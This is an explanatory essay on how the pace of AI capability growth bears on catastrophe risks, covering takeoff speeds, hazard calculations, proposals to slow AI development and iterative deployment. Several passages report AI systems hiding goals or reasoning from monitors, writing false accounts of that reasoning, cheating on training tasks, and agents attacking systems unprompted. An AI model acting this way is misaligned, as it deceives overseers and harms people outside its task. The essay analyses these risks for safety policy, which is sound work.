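# How the speed of AI capability growth affects the risk of catastrophe

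## What speed means here, and which risks it is said to affect

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe in several ways, and many researchers argue that the danger depends on how quickly AI improves. Catastrophe here means the death of a large share of humanity, or a permanent loss of people's power to decide their own future. *Capability growth* is the increase over time in what the strongest AI systems can do, including those their makers have not released. The *frontier* is the strongest systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them.

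The statement "fast AI progress is dangerous" covers several claims, because there are several dangers and several kinds of speed. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

### Routes to catastrophe

A *route* is a distinct causal path from advanced AI to catastrophe. In the loss-of-control route, AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this danger should rise with capability, because a more capable system is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

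In misuse, a person or group uses AI to do harm they could not otherwise do, mainly by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that systems well short of general human ability could already pose significant misuse risks. Misuse may therefore become a serious threat before loss of control does.

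Conflict between states could follow if a government expects AI to give a rival a decisive military lead, or to neutralise the nuclear forces that deter an attack. Striking first can then look safer than waiting. Another risk, called concentration of power, is that a company, a government or a faction inside one could use AI to seize and keep power. Surveillance, propaganda and policing have always needed the cooperation of many people, and AI could do much of that work without them.

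*Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It requires no attack or rogue system, and each replacement can look sensible on its own. This process could take decades, while a cyberattack may be over in hours, so a change in the pace of AI may not affect both risks equally.

### Four meanings of speed

People who call AI progress fast may mean that a given level of capability will arrive soon, or that capability will rise quickly once AI is near the human level. Forecasters call their estimates of arrival dates *timelines*. The period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it is called *takeoff*, and a fast takeoff is a short one. The arrival date does not determine how fast takeoff will be. Human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and take ten years to move far past people, or arrive in 2045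 and do so within a month.

Smoothness is another separate matter. Two companies' systems could improve by the same amount over a year, one through twelve small advances and the other through a single leap after eleven months without progress. Their average speeds are equal, but the company that leaps has no intermediate systems for its staff to study and correct. Leaps are more likely where there is an *overhang*, meaning unused resources, such as chips, that would make progress jump once a restraint ends.

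Finally, speed can mean *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and people. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases over the same period.

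AI capabilities can advance at a different speed from their diffusion through the economy. Suppose a company's newest system does much of the company's own research, so that each successor takes two months to build instead of a year. The company keeps these systems in-house, while hospitals and banks go on using a two-year-old product because contracts, liability rules and staff training change slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination of fast internal progress and slow outside adoption particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of the gains until the company decided to deploy them. Firms could also adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without any dramatic jump in capability.

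Some disagreements about the future of AI disappear once people specify which speed they mean. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because one prediction is about capability and the other is about economic impact. Other disagreements remain even after people specify the speed, such as whether adoption matters more than capability for the risk of catastrophe.

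### Where the takeoff debate came from

The argument about takeoff goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this mechanism *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors. In the same paper, Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

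The debate takes its terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the research group AI Impacts summarises Bostrom's scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff will be gradual. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI will transform the world before the better one arrives. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

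A doubling in four years is about 19 percent growth a year, so a takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense is still extremely fast, and it could count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Bostrom's definition also concerns what AI can do, while Christiano's concerns what the economy produces. If a laboratory made large gains in AI capability and kept them to itself, those gains would count toward a takeoff under Bostrom's definition but not under Christiano's.

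### How risk adds up over time

Comparing fast and slow growth requires a measure of risk over time. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard added up over a period is the *cumulative hazard*, $H$, and the probability that the catastrophe happens during that period is $1 - e^{-H}$.

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is $12 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference is small over short periods, but over ten years at the same rate the cumulative hazard reaches 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the probability of catastrophe is about 70 percent.

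Hazards from separate routes also add up, as long as each catastrophe is counted only under the route where it began. In an invented example, loss of control contributes 0.6 percent a month and misuse 0.4 percent, for a total of 1 percent. A policy that halves the hazard from loss of control but doubles the hazard from misuse raises the total to 1.1 percent, though it would look like a success to someone who looked only at loss of control.

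How speed affects the total risk depends on whether the hazard is a state hazard or a step hazard. *State hazard* builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the Earth has been exposed for another year. *Step hazard* comes with each advance to a stronger system, however long the advance takes. The entry traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, with some earlier mentions, and offers AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk.

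That classification is too simple here. Gan puts AI in both categories. Training a stronger model is risky because nobody yet knows what its properties will be. But the longer a model stays in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Chances for misuse also accumulate, because a system that can help with a cyberattack remains available to attackers even if nobody builds a better one.

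Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts both kinds of hazard into one expression. Leaving safety research aside for the moment, the hazard at capability level $F$ is

$$h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}$$

where $h(F)$ is the state hazard at that level, $k(F)$ is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and $\dot{F}$ is the pace at which capability rises. Halve the pace and the step hazard per month halves too, but the climb lasts twice as long, so the step hazard for the whole climb is unchanged. The state hazard has twice as many months in which to build up.

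Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the climb from human-level AI to far stronger AI carries a total step hazard of 0.30 and a constant state hazard of 0.01 a month. An 18-month climb gives a cumulative hazard of 0.48 and a probability of catastrophe of about 38 percent. A 36-month climb raises these to 0.66 and about 48 percent, so under these assumptions slowing down increases the risk.

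The result changes once safety knowledge grows during the extra months. Gan multiplies the expression by a factor that shrinks as this knowledge accumulates. If research during the longer climb halved every hazard, the cumulative hazard would drop from 0.66 to 0.33 and the probability of catastrophe to about 28 percent, compared with 38 percent for the fast climb. With slower growth, people reach each level better prepared but spend longer there, and which effect is larger depends mainly on how productive the safety research is.

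### Speed as a shared stressor

Safety research is one of several kinds of preparation that take time. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, need to run experiments and learn from failures. Legislators need to understand a danger before they can write a rule for it. Defenders have to patch software or develop vaccines, and courts, schools and employers take years to change their habits. Faster capability growth leaves all these groups less time before the next, stronger system arrives, which makes speed a *shared stressor* that strains many safeguards at once.

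AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out the underlying reasoning. Advancing AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, other technologies and society. People need time to make better-than-random choices, such as time to notice a problem while it is small or to understand a situation before they respond. If events move too fast for this, human choices stop shaping the outcome, and a future that nobody steers is likely to be bad by human standards. The page compares this to driving a car, which travels some distance before the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes don't help if the obstacle is too near.

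Each kind of speed leaves less time for something different. An early arrival date leaves fewer years to prepare before dangerous systems exist. A short takeoff leaves less time to learn from systems that are already strong. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 that researchers and policymakers would have little time to absorb the evidence from the first serious accidents. A jump in capability removes the intermediate systems from which people might have learned, and rapid diffusion mostly reduces the time society has to adjust.

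How much harm this does depends on the *adaptation lag*, the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and of a working defence, rule or custom that counters it. If one new dangerous capability arrives each year and the lag is two years, about two such capabilities are uncountered at any moment. If the rate of arrival doubles and the lag stays the same, there are four. But if the lag also halves, because defenders have better AI too, the number stays at two.

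AI Impacts lists that last possibility as a counterargument, saying that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the processes that create them. This objection is stronger than another on the list, that deliberate steering may play little part in whether civilisations survive, because it concerns lags that people can observe. But it is unlikely to hold equally everywhere, since an AI system can write a software patch in minutes, while a clinical trial still needs patients and a treaty still needs signatories.

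The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, came out in January 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, its writers had to issue updates that October and November because capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual report. The writers moved to a quicker schedule within a year, but publishing an update is much easier than passing a law.

Many people who want slower growth believe that the strain from speed affects every route to catastrophe. Others doubt that halting development is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once any risky technology exists, further development can lower risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. On their account, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is then typically above zero and may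 be high. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the safety gained by waiting against the disease, ageing and other dangers that people face in the meantime. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But that calculation concerns the life expectancy of people now alive, which includes ordinary deaths, so the schedule it favours may not be the one with the least risk of catastrophe.

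The effect of slower capability growth may also differ between routes to catastrophe. An extra year that helps alignment researchers could also help a rival state catch up, which might make conflict more or less likely. The extra year could have almost no effect on gradual disempowerment if that depends on how fast employers and governments adopt the systems they already have. Views differ on whether slower growth lowers the risk on every route, only some, or none.

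## The case that slower growth lowers every risk

The broadest view is that slower capability growth would lower the risk of every kind of AI catastrophe, because the precautions against them all take time, even though their causes differ.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this reasoning to institutions. If AI greatly speeds up research, institutions will face many hard decisions and have far less time than usual to make them. Trustworthy AI might help with some of these decisions, but others will come before such AI exists.

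Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, applies the case for slower growth to human extinction. At each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity. Carlsmith expects AI to do much of this safety research eventually, but thinks it will still matter how long the AI has to work on it. He writes that people who oppose any restraint, yet admit that some realistic futures require it, are in effect planning to die in those futures. This argument doesn't apply to someone who finds such futures unrealistic. It also leaves open whether any slowdown that governments could actually achieve would help, which Carlsmith considers the harder question.

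### What each response needs time for

Alignment researchers can't meet a short deadline just by hiring more people, because many of their experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a team might train a model, find that it cheats on tests, change the training, and train again to see whether the cheating has stopped or has only become harder to detect. Extra researchers could try more variations at once, but they would still have to wait for one round to finish before designing the next.

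Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in July 2026 that a few months would not be enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that a capable model with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on tests to reveal every failure. In his view, they may have to stop several times on the way to much stronger AI and start again with a different design.

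Safe designs may also be slower. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can read and check for signs of deception. Kokotajlo imagines a model that instead reasons in an internal code and is five times as efficient. A company in a race would be tempted to use that model, even though people could no longer read its reasoning.

Racing also affects training data. Some of the coding exercises that companies use have no honest solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies try to remove these exercises, but Kokotajlo says competition keeps this work from being their top priority.

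More time for alignment research mainly protects against loss of control. It also protects somewhat against concentration of power, because methods that reveal a model's real goals could also show that a company had secretly trained it to serve the company's interests.

Governments usually move more slowly than researchers. After legislators draft and pass a bill, an agency still has to hire people who understand the technology well enough to enforce the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei notes that AI models took only four years, the length of one American presidential term, to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

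Law can protect against more of the routes to catastrophe than any other response. Governments can require safety tests that make loss of control less likely, or safeguards that make misuse harder. They can also limit what companies and officials do with AI, which guards against concentration of power, and negotiate treaties that make war less likely.

Defenders need time to find weaknesses and fix them. After someone finds a flaw in a program, programmers have to write a patch and users have to install it. This work protects mainly against misuse, but it also makes loss of control less dangerous, because an AI system that escaped its developers would probably need to break into other people's computers. Kokotajlo worries less about misuse than about the other dangers, since defenders will usually have more money and better AI than criminals. The exception is biological weapons, where one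 terrorist with a well-designed pathogen might overcome much larger defences.

The rest of society adjusts over years. Workers retrain, schools revise what they teach, and courts work out how old laws apply to new cases. Kokotajlo points out that people have political power partly because the economy and the army depend on them, and that a government which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to care about them. Slower growth gives people time to find other sources of income and influence, which protects against gradual disempowerment and concentration of power. AI companies are automating their own jobs first and other people's last. Kokotajlo would prefer the opposite order, so that the public would understand what AI can do before it started to improve itself.

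A response can fall behind AI progress while it is being prepared. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete on its own. If this task length doubles every $D$ months and a response takes $L$ months to prepare, then AI can do tasks $2^{L/D}$ times as long when the response is ready as when the work began.

Lawmakers might take 24 months to respond to the problems posed by AI that can do one-hour tasks. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 4 months, it doubles six times in that period, and AI can do 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, by the time they finish. If it doubles every 8 months, it doubles three times, and AI can do eight-hour tasks.

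Halving the rate of growth therefore shrinks the gap from 64 to its square root, 8, which is one reason to expect even a moderate slowdown to help a lot. But preparing the response in 12 months instead of 24 would shrink it just as much, so the calculation supports faster lawmaking as much as slower AI. Also, AI that does tasks 64 times as long isn't necessarily 64 times as dangerous. A law against one kind of attack may be useless after six doublings, while a law that requires outside inspection of every new model could still work.

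### From Grace's essay to Amodei's

For years, slowing AI down was an unpopular idea even among people who feared that AI would cause human extinction. In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people in AI safety were willing to try to design a perfectly good superhuman machine, but dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. Grace had no strong view on whether a particular slowdown would be wise, but thought that the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved real thought.

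Grace also argued that restraint is common. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though countries have no explicit agreement against it. These cases show that people can leave a valuable technology undeveloped for decades, though the vaccine ban also shows that caution can lead to deaths. The cases are weaker evidence about AI, because no company or government was racing to clone people.

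One objection that Grace collected is that safety research may be nearly useless until dangerous systems are close, because researchers have nothing realistic to study before then. If so, an early delay gains little, and the best plan might be to get as near to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei compares studying alignment on those models to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

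By September 2026, when the essay came out, two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group, no better aligned but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

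Researchers can learn a great deal about how alignment succeeds and fails by studying current models, which was not true of the models of 2023. Amodei therefore believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spend the time on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

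Amodei's reasoning answers the objection about early work as it applies to alignment research. A pause in 2023 would have delayed every later model by the same amount, so researchers would have had no more time with advanced models before the dangerous ones arrived. A slowdown now gives them more of that time. The objection was always weaker for the other responses, because legislators can set up an agency before a dangerous model exists and companies can replace insecure software at any time. For those responses, a year gained in 2023 would have been about as useful as a year gained in 2026.

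The objection is also a reason to prepare for a slowdown well before it is needed, because a plan to stop at the last safe moment fails if nobody is able to stop. Carlsmith calls this preparation "building the brakes". In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies took a similar position in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central claim is that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

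### Plan A

The most detailed version of the argument is *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published the same month. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at almost everything, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040.

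Axios' *First look* reports that the authors expect this slower schedule to ease several problems at once: loss of control, too little time for governments to make policy, concentrated power and mass job loss. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that they want development to take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

The extra years most clearly help prevent loss of control. Human experts can still check the work of AI at their own level, and AI systems from rival companies can monitor one another. Researchers use this period to build AI that is honest in ordinary conditions, then have vast numbers of these systems work on the harder problem of making superintelligence safe. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

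Slower progress also lets other companies and countries catch up with the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to spread power more widely and make war less likely, because a country that keeps up has less reason to fear that a rival's AI will soon make it defenceless.

But much of the plan's protection comes from measures other than the slowdown itself. Rivals catch up partly because the plan forces companies to publish how they train their models. People who lose their jobs receive a "citizens' dividend", which governments fund by charging for the right to add computing power and robots. Against terrorists, the plan relies on stronger defences, on AI that refuses dangerous requests, and on keeping the models themselves out of public hands so that nobody can remove the refusals. Kokotajlo admits that this last answer is perhaps the least satisfying. Without these measures, a slowdown might do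 a lot to reduce the risk of losing control of AI but much less to reduce the other risks.

Carlsmith is also more doubtful that restraint makes concentration of power less likely. He guesses that most other AI risks strengthen the case for restraint, but finds its effect on this one unclear, because many international schemes would put AI development under more central control. Plan A tries to avoid this by leaving each country to regulate its own companies.

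Even the slowed world changes fast. By 2032 or 2033 in the scenario, economic output is growing by about 85 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in less than 14 months, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent growth. Governments become alarmed and limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. He uses such figures to argue that even people who want rapid progress should like the plan, because its slow path is still faster than the rapid progress most of them imagine.

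The same figures weaken the claim that the plan gives society time to adjust. The plan slows the arrival of stronger AI, but expert-level AI still spreads through the economy within a few years, and most workers lose their jobs in less time than many people take to train for one. Kokotajlo expects the period to be "very bewildering and scary" and considers avoiding such upheaval a real advantage of a complete shutdown of development. Plan A therefore helps alignment researchers much more than it helps workers, schools and courts. The routes to catastrophe that depend on social adjustment, above all gradual disempowerment, may remain almost as dangerous as before.

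The plan's proponents don't present it as safe, but they think the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows the plan, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

### How much delay is enough

People who agree that slower growth would help still disagree about how much slower it needs to be. Slower growth also won't lower the risk if companies use the extra time to build new products and legislators use it for other business. Amodei accepts this and insists that developers use the time well. Plan A's publication rules also help put the time to good use, because they let scientists outside the companies work on the safety of the newest models.

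The extra time may also be too short. Even a long takeoff prevents the catastrophe only if safety research finishes before takeoff ends, and nobody knows how long that research will take.

Suppose one person thinks the research will take up to four years, with every length of time equally likely. By their estimate, extending the available time from one year to three raises the chance of success from 25 to 75 percent. Another person thinks it will take between 4 and 24 years, again with every length equally likely. By their estimate, the same extension doesn't improve the chance of success, and even ten years give only a 30 percent chance. Two people can therefore agree about why time matters and still disagree about whether a two-year delay is worth having.

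This is too strict for some risks. A hospital that fixes half of its insecure computers is safer than one that fixes none, and a partly effective law can still stop some attackers. The $N+1$ problem is most serious for loss of control, where a method that almost works on a superintelligent system may fail completely.

Amodei's hopes for a year or two make sense if alignment research is fairly close to success. Two months after his first essay, he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He wants companies to develop it slowly enough to steer it.

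The AI Futures Project disagrees about both how much time is needed and whether to stop. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China.

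A deal matters because the American lead is short. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts it at about seven months, shorter than even the delay Amodei hopes for. Kokotajlo thinks that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since they build on American progress, but he doesn't expect this to replace a deal.

Plan A would end the pause after about a decade. Alexander's main reason for not making it longer is that the agreement could collapse. If a treaty had a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting 10 years and only a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. Alexander also expects that a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips could secretly build dangerous AI after somewhat more than ten years. Over a few decades, better chips and methods could let much smaller groups do the same. The world would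 also remain exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that safe AI might help prevent. Kokotajlo treats ten years as a rough figure and would extend the pause if alignment research was going badly and the agreement looked stable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a worldwide halt with no end date. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that people would get no second attempt. If they are right, a fixed delay of two or ten years only postpones the disaster unless researchers find a safe method in time. An open-ended halt doesn't have to be permanent. Finke notes that a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would end the halt only once there is an established expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence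 work. Finke adds that others think people should never build AI above certain levels of capability.

People would still have to find a use for the time that a longer halt provides. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter who thinks alignment may be extraordinarily hard proposes raising human intelligence first and leaving the problem to smarter people. A co-author of the plan replies that raising intelligence across the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and might not happen in 60 even under a successful ban on AI. On that estimate, the halt would have to last several times as long as the one in Plan A.

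## The case for releasing AI early and in small steps

AI companies often argue that continuing to build stronger models makes the world safer. *Iterative deployment* means releasing AI in many small steps so that developers and society learn from each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate. The strategy depends on capability growing smoothly, though not necessarily slowly, and some of its supporters think starting early makes smooth growth more likely.

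### What small steps are meant to achieve

A fault in a weak model usually does little damage, and developers who find it can fix it before they build a stronger one. Laboratory tests catch only some faults, because users do things that no tester thought of. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, Shlegeris (2022) expects a slow takeoff to help in a similar way, because alignment problems would appear in systems well short of general human ability and companies would start to research them.

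Legislators, schools and banks learn from releases too, because rules are easier to write for a model people already use than for one that has only been forecast.

Each generation of models can also help align the next. An existing model can point out flaws in a new model's answers that human trainers would miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reports some success with these critiques. This requires small steps in capability, because a model will miss too many flaws in the answers of a far more capable one. OpenAI believes the method could extend to superintelligence but says nobody has proved it.

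Dividing an increase in AI capability into small steps makes it much safer only if the risk of each step shrinks faster than the step's size. Suppose one big step carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If four steps of a quarter the size carry 10 percent each, the total is $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34 percent, which is hardly better. If the risk instead falls with the square of the step's size, each small step carries 2.5 percent and the total is about 10 percent.

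The case for early, small releases is plausible where people learn from one step before they take the next, but less plausible for faults that a model conceals. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or written a false account of it.

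### OpenAI's record since GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI at first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company held back the full version because it worried that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now thinks that worry was mistaken, but in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

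Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. He says the GPT-2 release was already incremental, with OpenAI sharing what it had learned at each stage, and that the caution was responsible, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. The disagreement affects who has the burden of proof. In Brundage's version, a company widens access once it has learned enough from the previous stage. If holding GPT-2 back was simply a mistake, release is the default and anyone who wants to wait has to justify it.

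In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman proposed deploying weaker versions of AGI first, so that humanity would face fewer situations in which it has only one chance to get things right. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh its benefits, for example because it helped malicious users or accelerated an unsafe race. One reader replied that ChatGPT had already accelerated the race massively. If so, developers and the public learned the most from a release that also left them less time to apply what they learned.

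OpenAI was more open to slowing down in its 2026 statements. In April, Altman said he expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment, but that an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development when necessary.

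OpenAI then slowed down on its own, pausing training of its most advanced models in September and delaying GPT-6.1 Astra a week later. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

Altman still makes the original argument. In October he said that the benefits of AI justify accepting some misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). In November he called the attacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face, lessons in a learning process. He also said that the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality, according to a Chinese report of the same appearance (凤凰网, 2026, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全*). But he told the same audience that the moment called for "more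 caution, not less caution" (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

At the end of the month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to capability, with safeguards in place before each increase. This is still a strategy of small steps, but the check now comes before a company builds the stronger model.

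The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from a model that OpenAI had not released. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a few OpenAI staff used a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor.

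The episode shows that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But it is stronger evidence for gradual access than for public release, because all the users were inside the company.

### Short timelines and a slow takeoff

Altman also wrote in the 2023 essay that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that human-level AI arrives soon and then improves gradually.

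*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) argues that reaching AGI soon is safer because an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. Its two writers, both outside OpenAI, were trying to make the best case for this position and did not fully accept it themselves. They concede that if takeoff were equally slow either way, a later start would be better, because everyone would have more time to prepare.

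One argument for releasing AI early is that companies could more easily agree to slow down at the critical moment. In 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most took the risks of AI seriously. Later there might be more companies, some of them Chinese or less careful, and an agreement would be harder to reach. Another argument is that a later start could leave a larger overhang of unused computing power.

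The writers also argue, as Amodei later did about alignment research, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. They apply this to regulation too, since legislators often respond only to dangers they can see. Amodei saw little use in a pause in 2023, but the writers go further and think it could make sense to speed up early to go more slowly later.

A commenter on the post objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology and companies mainly control how early it begins. If recursive self-improvement makes takeoff fast whenever it starts, starting early only leaves fewer years to prepare. The coordination argument has also weakened since 2023. The American lead over China has shrunk to about seven months, so an agreement among Western companies alone would not gain much time.

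### Whether a pause builds an overhang

Computing power that builds up during a pause could make AI research faster afterward. Suppose the compute available for AI research doubles every six months, and a one-year pause stops the research but not the production of chips. When the pause ends, companies have four times as much compute as when it began. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, research resumes at twice its old speed.

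Research would have accelerated without the pause too, so the fair comparison is between the two climbs. With the starting speed set to 1, the speed after $t$ years is $2^t$, and the first year without a pause produces

$$\int_0^1 2^t\,dt = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44$$

units of progress. After the pause, the same progress takes from $t = 1$ to $t = \log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, or about seven months. The pause therefore adds twelve months at today's level of capability and removes five months from the climb that follows.

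On these assumptions, the pause reduces the total value of preparation time if a month during the climb is worth more than about 2.4 months now. One commenter on the 2023 post guesses that time in takeoff is worth ten times as much for alignment research as time now, which would make the pause counterproductive. If the ratio were two, the pause would increase the total value.

All this assumes that companies can use the extra compute immediately. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for the same pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A true case would show a steady trend, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back towards the trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

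Only the land speed record came close to catching up with its old trend after an outside restraint. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again without quite reaching the old trend. The capacity of optical cables did catch up completely after a pause, but the pause came from a technical difficulty, not an outside restraint. Industry improved a great deal during the 13 years of Prohibition in the United States, yet Americans drank less afterwards than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

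Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, and a year later replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a banned field. Since AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, a pause in AI would probably slow the improvement of chips as well.

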